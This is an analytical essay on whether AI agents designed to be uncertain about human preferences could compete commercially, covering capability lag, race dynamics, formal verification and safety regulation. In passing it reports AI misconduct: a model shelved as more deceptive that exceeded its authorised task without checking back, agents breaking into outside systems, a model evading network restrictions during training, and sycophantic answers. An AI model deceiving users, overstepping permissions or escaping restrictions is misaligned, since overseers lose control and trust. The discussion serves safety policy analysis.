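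A preference-uncertain agent might have made the same mistake. Suppose it considers a user equally likely to want candour or flattery, gives a flattering answer and receives a thumbs-up. If its user model puts the approval rate for such answers at 80% among people who want flattery and 20% among people who want candour, the probability that this user wants flattery rises to 80%. If the model puts the rate among people who want candour at 60%, because they also enjoy praise, the probability rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. The second user model is better and makes the agent more cautious, but it may also lower the agent's ratings next week. A company would have to accept that in return for longer-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure.

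OpenAI's response included some of what Russell predicted. The company said one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and it promised more personalisation and more ways for people to choose how ChatGPT behaves. Both are ways to learn preferences from what customers say about themselves, and neither requires an AI that is explicitly uncertain about those preferences.

### Buyers who want reliability and buyers who object to limits

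The person who uses an agent at work is often not the one who decides whether to buy it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company whose engineers hated watching over approval prompts, but where skipping them was too great a security and legal risk. One engineer, Kai, had started building a tool that sent sensitive actions to a colleague for review, but dropped it when Anthropic released its classifier. He now uses the classifier for all the code he writes, but when Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, he checks each review himself.

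Anthropic chose this story to sell a product, so it is weak evidence of how common such buyers are or how much more they would pay. It does suggest that demand for deference might be strongest inside companies, where someone has a reason to count the losses a mistake would cause colleagues or the business. The company in the story was unwilling to accept a risk that its engineers might have taken, and Kai wants to be asked when a mistake would affect his colleagues. Anthropic also left the old default in place at first for its largest business customers, to give their administrators time to review the change. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

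Other buyers object to limits they didn't choose. The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, but that September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology in their work for the department.

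In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised functions. A federal judge in California had already struck down a parallel designation under a different law, ruling that it violated the company's right to free speech. In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider.

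The dispute was about what the seller forbids, not whether the machine defers to its user. A military buyer might well pay for an agent that stops on command and asks before taking an irreversible action. But it would want the agent to defer to the buyer's own officers, and the court accepted that a supplier's power to change the model could be a security risk.

Russell's design doesn't avoid this conflict, because his first principle refers to human preferences in general. An agent that gave weight to the preferences of people under surveillance might refuse the same work Anthropic refused. In *Human Compatible*, he considers a household robot that cares equally about everyone. He concludes that nobody would buy it, because it would leave its owner to help people in much greater need.

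## How far behind can a safer design be and still be adopted?

Customers can only buy what companies build, and companies and their investors will compare an agent that is uncertain about human preferences with the other products the company could sell that year. A lag in months is easier to assess when it is translated into work the agent could or couldn't do.

### What a lag takes away

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, at a success rate of 50%, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a rival design follows the same path L months later, its time horizon is

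27 hours ÷ 2^(L / 3.6).

A design 12 months behind has missed 3.3 doublings, so it handles tasks of about 2.7 hours. The table also shows results for a seven-month doubling time, the trend METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 hours | 20 hours |
| 6 months | 8.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 months | 2.7 hours | 8.2 hours |
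| 24 months | 16 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 36 months | 1.6 minutes | 46 minutes |

These figures are only an illustration, since they assume that the doubling time is steady and that the rival design improves at the same rate as the frontier. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, 15 months before METR's report, allows a rough check. The formula gives it a horizon of 1.5 hours with the faster doubling and 6.1 hours with the slower. The newsletter Understanding AI put it at around three hours, which is between the two.

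The measurements are also uncertain. When METR (2026) updated its test in January, the upper limit for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks are tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, and he finds that these lengths grow much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If he is right, a month of delay reduces useful ability by less than the left-hand column implies.

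How much a customer loses by using a design that trails the leader depends on how long their tasks are. Someone who wants help with half-hour jobs might hardly notice a 12-month lag, while a company that hands over whole projects would notice at once. A constant lag is also easier to accept than it sounds, because a year later the trailing design can do everything the leader does today. But by then the leader will have improved, and customers will have got used to what it can do.

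### A lag that customers already accept

Open-weight models are the best available evidence that a product can survive a lag. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

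Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier reported four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Even estimates for a single model can differ widely. Raschka's method put Kimi K3 95 days behind at release, whereas thezvi guessed about six months in *On Kimi K3* because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

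Many people use these models anyway. According to Technically, Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, and Chinese open-weight models came to process most of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, and OpenRouter's customers are people who like to compare models. But Moonshot also had paying customers, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

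Price and control explain much of this. The Decoder notes that open-weight models are much cheaper to run than closed ones. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it, and know that the supplier can't withdraw it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will be used more for repetitive automation, where being a few months behind in ability presumably matters least.

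So a lag of three to six months is clearly survivable, and perhaps one of ten months is too. In the illustration, a six-month lag already cuts the time horizon by more than two thirds. There is little evidence about a lag of two years, and open-weight developers have an advantage that the maker of a new design might lack, because they use the same basic technology as the leaders and can copy what works. For example, Thezvi thinks Kimi K3 learned partly from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. The maker of a design with a different structure couldn't copy as much from the leaders.

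A team that trained an open-weight model to handle uncertainty about its user, or put a wrapper like REVOIR around one, would start months behind the frontier instead of years. But one such model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even this approach would strain a university's budget.

### Would safety sell the way price and control do?

Safety is harder to sell than price or control, because the buyer receives the full benefit of those two and can check them almost immediately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does 100 jobs a month and each is worth $50 when it succeeds. The leading agent succeeds on 90% of them and a safer one, some months behind, succeeds on 80%. The safer agent therefore produces $500 less value a month. If a serious accident costs $50,000, the safer agent makes up the difference by lowering the monthly chance of an accident by one percentage point.

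That may be a good bargain, but few buyers could discover it for themselves. If the monthly chance of an accident falls from 2% to 1%, a customer can expect one accident every 100 months instead of every 50. Most would change software several times before they noticed the difference, whereas they would see a lower price on the first bill. Large companies could notice more easily, since one with 1,000 such agents would see about 10 accidents a month instead of 20.

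The popularity of open-weight models suggests that many buyers don't demand strong safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

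Refusing dangerous requests mostly protects other people, however, and some users regard refusals as a defect. An agent that asks before sending a salary file to the wrong team protects its user. A customer could easily want an agent that rarely refuses but is very deferential. The open-weight market is good evidence that buyers will trade ability for something they value, but rather weak evidence about whether they value deference.

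### Why the lag might grow

A safer design that starts a year behind might fall further behind. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people take turns choosing between two technologies. Each person's payoff is how much they like the technology itself, plus an amount r for every earlier adopter, so the winner can depend on who happens to choose first. Suppose someone values a safer design at 10 and the incumbent at 6, and r is 0.1. They will choose the incumbent once it leads by more than 40 adopters, because 40 × 0.1 cancels the difference of 4. After that, people who prefer the safer design choose the incumbent too, and its lead keeps growing.

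In AI, a large user base brings revenue, data about how people use the product, and software that other companies build around it. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that an idea may also win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Today's AI chips are extremely good at multiplying large blocks of numbers. Tree search suits them less well because each simulated continuation depends on the results of earlier ones. The modular systems of logic and probability that Russell favours could suit them even less. This handicap needn't prevent adoption. AssistanceZero relies on a neural network for much of its work, and the assistant ran fast enough for Minecraft on an old graphics card.

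Companies scaling AI have far more money than researchers working on safer designs. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion in 2026. When Russell's centre at Berkeley opened in 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million over five years. At the 2026 rate, American companies spend that much roughly every five minutes. Most of the $600 billion pays for buildings and computers, not research, but researchers need those computers to find out whether an idea works at scale.

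Russell expects the incentive to stay with the existing approach to grow. In his 2024 talk, he put the cash value of artificial general intelligence at 15 quadrillion dollars or more, which makes even a trillion-dollar data centre a small expense by comparison, and said that every step closer makes it harder to change direction. He compared the industry to an imaginary history of aviation in which breeding giant birds attracts nearly all the investment and the aeroplane looks like the inferior technology, even though the birds eat their passengers or drop them in the ocean.

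The joke describes lock-in well, but it relies on the listener knowing that aeroplanes work. The best assistance-game agent builds houses in Minecraft, which is a less convincing demonstration than the Wright brothers' flight. Russell's remedy is to found AI safety companies on a scale comparable to the existing ones, but investors would probably want to see a stronger demonstration before funding them.

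AI that helps with AI research may be another source of lock-in. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up. If the best models are also the best research assistants, their owners will extend their lead over anyone who has to use weaker ones. A rival that rents the leading models would get some of the same help, but not from the stronger models that companies keep for themselves.

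### How neural networks overtook the incumbent

Neural networks now look locked in, but they once had to displace an established method. In computer vision, most researchers used hand-designed detectors until 2012, when a three-person team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, the field's main competition. For 15.3% of pictures, none of the network's five guesses named the object, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years neural networks had taken over the field.

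The Toronto team trained its network on two graphics cards made for video games. Hooker gives an example from the same period of how much hardware mattered. In 2012 Google needed 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. The central ideas had existed since the 1980s, but they weren't practical until there was cheap hardware, which the video game industry had paid for.

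A preference-uncertain agent could benefit from other people's spending in the same way, by running on the incumbents' chips and starting from open weights. But it doesn't yet have a test like ImageNet, which the whole field already cared about when the neural network won it by a margin too large to dismiss. AssistanceZero also beat its rivals by a wide margin, but on a game its developers had designed and against assistants far weaker than a commercial language model. If the field agreed on a test of how well assistants serve people whose wishes they have to discover, investors could compare the agent with its competitors. If the agent won only narrowly, past cases give less reason to expect that it would be adopted.

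### A model of the race

Even a developer that prefers the safer design may fear losing to one that doesn't. Bove quotes Russell's view that each head of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would take their place and investors would remove them.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had given this problem a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and the first to finish wins outright. It has these variables:

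- c, a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ;
- s, the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (perfect safety);
- e, the teams' enmity, from 0 (each is just as happy for another team to win) to 1 (another team's victory is as bad as disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e. Otherwise, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

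Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ / e.

The leader can afford safety up to Δ/e and no more (or full safety, if Δ/e is above 1).

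This suggests that the leader can accept a delay equal to its lead divided by e. If a perfectly safe design takes 12 months longer to build than a completely unsafe one, and the leader is three months ahead, Δ is 0.25. When e is 1, the leader can take only a quarter of the available precautions, and the chance of disaster is 75%. When e is 0.5, it can take half of them. When e is 0.25 or below, it can build the perfectly safe design without being overtaken.

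More teams make the race more dangerous because the two best are likely to be closer together. With μ and e both equal to 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, and the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Information about capability also makes the race more dangerous. If two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. In 2026 the teams' knowledge was somewhere in between, because anyone could look up the scores of released models but, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached those scores earlier with private ones. Raising μ makes the race safer, because when differences in capability are large compared with the delay that safety causes, leads are longer and the leader can be more careful.

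The model has a single prize and nothing for second place, but open-weight developers come second every year and stay in business. That suggests a lower e, at least while developers are competing for customers rather than for a decisive advantage over everyone else. The model also leaves out any reward for safety from customers or governments, which would reduce how much a careful team loses by being slow. However, it assumes that a team suffers fully from a disaster it causes. A company that expected others to bear most of the damage would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

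### Companies that held back a model

Developers sometimes accept a delay. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for about nine months because it worried about misuse. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became a household name before Claude reached the public in March 2023. The delay didn't ruin Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 led all models on Raschka's index in December 2026.

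GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant case for preference-uncertain agents because its reported problems were failures of deference. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved it. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

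Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at asking permission before continuing or using outside tools. A company that cared only about beating its rivals on benchmarks would have had a reason to accept that trade-off and release the model.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had recently broken into another company's systems and an Australian health database, so another incident could have been very expensive. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a few days earlier, a different model had got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI responded by suspending training, testing and other use of its most powerful models wherever they involved tools. This interrupted the development of future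 products as well as a launch, in the same month that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI gave up fairly little, since it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and keep improving the underlying model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Changing to a design a year behind would mean giving up several releases in a row while competitors kept theirs, which no leading company has yet done voluntarily.

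## Could a legal safety standard make up for a weaker product?

No leading company has volunteered to sell a design a year behind its rivals, but a law could make all of them switch to weaker designs at once. If a government bans designs that fail a safety standard, a compliant agent only has to beat other compliant agents and whatever people would use instead of AI.

In the discussion of lags, one invented agent produced $4,500 of value a month and a safer one produced $4,000. In an open market, the safer agent loses unless buyers notice the accidents it prevents. If the law removes the stronger agent, the safer one might compete with older software worth $1,000 a month. It would then win even if it were years behind the frontier and produced only $1,500.

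The law also has to make cheating unprofitable. If the best legal agent produces $4,000 a month, a customer who secretly uses the banned agent gains an extra $500 a month. If inspectors catch 5% of offenders each month, the penalty has to exceed $10,000. If the best legal agent produces only $1,500, the customer gains $3,000 a month by cheating, and the penalty has to exceed $60,000. A standard can therefore make up for a weaker product, but it needs more enforcement as the product gets weaker.

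### Russell's proposal

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that AI providers should have to show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it, as is required for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. He said this should apply even if providers cannot meet the requirement.

He admitted that nobody could yet write a criterion that excluded only the systems that threaten humanity. He therefore proposed starting with plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself, breaking into other computers, or helping someone make a biological weapon. Regulators would withdraw any system that did these things and might fine its maker. Avoiding these behaviours would not prove a system safe, but he hoped the rules would push developers to make their systems more predictable.

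In his 2024 talk, Russell called these limits red lines and said developers should prove in advance that a system won't cross them, with a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch as backups. He wanted the lines to be clear enough for a machine to detect violations, and easy to defend against heavy lobbying.

Russell would change the hardware to deal with people who ignore the law. Computers today run almost any program that hasn't been identified as malicious, and he wants them to run only programs that have been verified as safe. At first the machine could check for a digital signature from an authorised producer. Later, each program would come with its own proof of safety, a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick because each step has to follow a fixed rule. For example, a program might carry a proof that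 it never writes outside its own area of memory. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so the user doesn't have to trust the program's author. Russell also suggests that vendors release new software only for machines that make these checks, to give people a reason to switch.

He says companies respond that they can't make confident statements about the safety of their systems, so a rule requiring such statements would let China take over. He thinks this is a problem with the technology they chose. His story about giant passenger birds ends with the same point. The US aviation regulator refuses to certify the birds until the breeders can prove that accidents will be rare, so the breeders lobby Congress, which abolishes the rules.

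In the story, aeroplanes could replace the birds, but if nothing else could fly, refusing to certify the birds would mean that nobody flew. Russell accepts that, under the same rule, no AI system could be sold if none passed. In September 2026 he criticised a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the AI race and gain time for safety work. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), Russell replied that an aircraft enters service once it has passed its tests, even if they take more than a year.

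### Can anyone state the standard precisely?

Each red line needs a definition. An agent that starts a second copy of itself to share a task might be doing what its user asked. A security tester breaks into computers with the owner's permission, using the same commands as a criminal. An explanation of how a virus spreads could help a student or a terrorist. Detecting a violation therefore requires knowing who gave permission for what, and sometimes what the user intends. Russell told Sinha in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct* that enforcing such limits was possible in principle but very difficult in practice, because nobody understands how the systems work.

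A standard could instead set a maximum probability of failure. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Russell compared AI with European nuclear plants, which must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said that some AI engineers put the risk of human extinction at 60 or 70%, leaving the industry "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Those figures give a factor of at most 7 million, and less if the engineers meant the risk over many years, but the gap is still enormous. The AI engineers' figures are opinions, though, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other known parts.

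A developer could hardly establish such a low failure rate by testing alone. To be 95% confident that fewer than one use in 10 million ends in a serious failure, the developer would need to observe about 30 million uses without one. A popular assistant gets that many in a day, but only after release, when the developer would discover a catastrophic failure too late to prevent the damage.

### The case for guarantees

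*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mathematical guarantee as the alternative. Russell is one of the paper's 17 authors. The approach has three components: a world model that describes what the AI's actions will do, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI or its outputs against both.

Suppose an AI chooses doses of a drug that becomes toxic above 100 mg in the body. In the world model, the body clears half of the drug between doses. If the patient starts with none and each dose is at most 50 mg, the level can never pass 100 mg. Even at 100 mg, the body clears 50 mg before the next dose, which adds back at most 50 mg. This argument covers any number of doses, which no finite test could do. The verifier can check each dose against the 50 mg limit without examining the network that proposed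 it.

If a patient with poor kidney function clears only a third of the drug between doses, 50 mg doses can raise the level to 150 mg. The proof is still valid, but its world model is wrong for this patient. A more cautious model could include any clearance rate of a third or more, which lowers the maximum dose to 33 mg. The guarantee then covers more patients, but some get less of the drug than they could safely take.

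Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence that dangerous systems are safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since helped cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the demand for theory, but bridge engineers mostly rely on tested materials and generous safety margins, and seldom on proofs.

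They also expect the cost per system to fall, because a developer has to pay for extensive tests again with every new model but can reuse a specification and a verifier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that AI coding agents could make formal verification, which means proving that software meets its specification, affordable on a large scale. AI systems already write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so they can presumably write long proofs about software too, if someone has correctly stated what to prove.

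### Objections from the physical world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for the available tools to verify. Proofs that treat a network's numbers as exact also don't apply to real computers, which round them. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their verifier can check each output instead of the network itself.

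His objection to the world model is harder to answer. He argues that using one only moves the problem, since someone then has to show the model matches reality. One of the paper's examples is an AI that approves DNA sequences for manufacture if the risk of harm is provably low. To prove that a new sequence is safe for people, a verifier would need a model of its effects in the human body. Hatfield-Dodds described a similar proposal as asking for about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

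Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 1,000, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Keeping it at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. An agent that works for days might take many more than 1,000 steps.

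They also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof has to rule out all of them, so an AI could know enough to cause a disaster long before anyone could prove that it wouldn't. People might also be unable to read its model. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to act on.

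The paper suggests checking a plan against everything people might do, without predicting what they will do. This can make the guarantee useless. For example, a delivery robot that has to allow for any pedestrian jumping in front of it at any moment can only stay still.

Nayebi showed that no checker works for every agent, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit that applies to every sound verification system, however much computing power it has. Developers could choose designs that are easy to verify, as Russell wants them to, so such limits matter less for a legal standard than they might seem.

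Verification is a long way from covering general-purpose AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current techniques can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations of English rules into formal logic are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. Someone might want "never delete a file without approval" but get a formula that also allows approval after the deletion, so the verifier would prove the wrong property. The only approach the survey found in commercial use is monitoring an agent as it runs, and the guarantees from this cover one step or a few.

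In 2024, a British government programme set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity, where the object being verified is usually software and proofs require fewer assumptions about the outside world.

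A strict proof requirement for general-purpose assistants would therefore ban all of them today, including any built as assistance games. Narrower requirements look achievable. *AI Security Priorities* gives the example of proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems, which would help enforce the red line on hacking.

### Can a standard reach other countries and open weights?

Russell wants governments across the world to set red lines, as Fortune (2023) reported. A single large market could start, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. That might give a safer design its first customers. But people elsewhere could still use the stronger product, and an unsafe system running abroad could attack computers anywhere.

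Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone who has downloaded one can keep it. In ERR's interview, Russell says that nobody can stop software from spreading, so manufacturers have to build the safety lock into chips. In his testimony, he notes that very few companies make advanced chips and that their factories cost tens of billions of dollars. A government can inspect a few factories far more easily than millions of computers.

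However, chips already in use have no such lock. People could keep running existing models on them, and in December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed one. Proof-carrying code is also poorly suited to language models. The program that runs a language model is fairly simple, and the model's abilities are in the billions of numbers that the program reads. A proof that the program manages memory correctly doesn't show whether the model will help to design a virus. To enforce that red line, the proof would have to cover the model's behaviour, and so would face all the difficulties of verification again. A digital signature avoids those difficulties, but someone has to decide whose models to sign.

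Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* argues that safer AI is technically feasible but agreement is hard to reach, because American AI companies are at odds with their own government and the United States is at odds with China. A government can act quickly against a company in its own country. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports that the US Commerce Department had Anthropic suspend its new model, Fable 5, three days after release because of the model's hacking abilities. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The kind of safety standard Russell wants might have to keep the strongest products off the market for years, while their makers and customers pressed for their return.

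He also told Gilman that the White House had begun to discuss an approval system like the one for medicines, which would have been unthinkable six months earlier. But the head of one AI company had told him that governments wouldn't step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

### What happened when laws demanded new technology

In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. No car on sale came close to meeting these limits. Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter, which turns these gases into less harmful ones, in the 1950s. The lead in petrol ruined it, so the government also had to get unleaded petrol into filling stations.

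The manufacturers asked for more time, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused. In 1973 a federal court told the agency to reconsider, and the agency gave them another year under weaker interim limits. Even so, most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year. Further delays put off the full hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. The law forced manufacturers to mass-produce a technology that nobody had been selling within five years, but it took about a decade to achieve most of what the law required.

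The regulator could check compliance by measuring grams of pollutant per mile at the exhaust pipe, without understanding the engine. The law didn't specify how to meet the limits. Honda, then a small carmaker, met the original 1975 limits in government tests with a new engine and no catalytic converter. Most of the industry kept its existing engines and added converters to the exhaust, which this report would call retrofitting.

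The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, is the best precedent for international enforcement. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes but cut back the work around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and expanded it again in 1986. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The parties agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The companies that had made CFCs sold many of the replacements.

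The Montreal Protocol started with a modest target, which let governments act before substitutes were ready for every use, and they raised the target as the substitutes improved. An AI standard could likewise start with a few red lines and require stronger proofs later. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to change. Scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air, which wouldn't reveal an unlicensed AI model. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

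Nuclear power is less encouraging, although Russell uses it as a model. All commercial reactors operating in the United States use ordinary water as a coolant. The US Navy chose this design for submarines in the early 1950s, before licensing of civilian plants began, so regulation didn't create its lead. But the general design criteria the regulator adopted in 1971 were written for water-cooled plants, so developers of reactors cooled by gas or molten salt had to work out with the regulator which rules applied to them. In 2019 Congress ordered a framework for any reactor technology, due by the end of 2027.

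Approval can also be very expensive. NuScale said it spent over $500 million on its application for a small reactor, even though the design used the familiar coolant, water. The regulator approved no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Licensing wasn't the only cause, since high costs, weak growth in demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island all contributed. But a strict regime doesn't guarantee that a safer design will replace the old one. Buyers may turn to something else, as American utilities turned to coal and gas.

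Laws on cars and CFCs show that regulation can force companies to develop technology that nobody yet sells, when the basic science is known and regulators can measure the result. Russell's proposal would require more than those laws did, because researchers don't yet have a way to measure general safety or a design they know how to certify.

### Which designs would a standard favour?

Even a standard that met all these conditions might not favour assistance games. In a footnote to his testimony, Russell calls them a general framework for provably safe AI but says they are far from ready to be a required template. Dalrymple and colleagues mention them as one way to obtain a safety specification, but warn that what people do often fits several sets of preferences. Someone who always takes the bus may like buses or just hate paying for parking, and observing more bus trips would not show which.

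Their approach doesn't require the AI to be built in any particular way. A large language model behind a verifier would pass if its outputs met the specification. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers guarantees of this kind for the software around a model, whatever the model's aims. These guarantees cover only actions and events that the designers have described formally. A standard based on red lines could therefore reward companies for putting a verified barrier around the models they already have, much as carmakers added catalytic converters to their existing engines.

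The red lines also have little to do with deference. An agent could respect them all and still send the salary file to the wrong team without asking. A preference-uncertain agent might break into a computer if it wrongly concluded that its user wanted this and had permission. Its guarantee depends on a good prior and a good user model, which would be harder for a regulator to check than a log of the agent's actions.

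If the standard relied on heavy testing instead of proof, it would suit the largest developers best, because they have the most users and data and could afford the tests. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the leading companies' calls for regulation as requests for protection from competition. A university group with a promising assistance-game agent might be unable to pay for certification, even if its design was safer.

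A rule about deference would help preference-uncertain agents more directly. Regulators could give an agent realistic tasks with irreversible consequences and require it to ask whenever a reliable user's answer would be worth more than the delay. An agent that keeps explicit probabilities would be easier to audit because it could show its calculation. But a language model with a wrapper like REVOIR could too, and a model trained to ask good questions might pass the test without showing any calculation. The companies with the strongest models could therefore meet such a rule without giving up their lead.

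## How close do current laws come to such a standard?

As of December 2026, no law in Europe or the United States requires developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before selling it. Most of the rules in force require developers to write down how they judge risk, follow their own plans and report accidents. The question here is whether any of these rules would help a preference-uncertain agent compete with a stronger rival.

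### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Article 55* also requires providers of the most advanced models to test them by state-of-the-art methods, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission counts loss of control among those risks.

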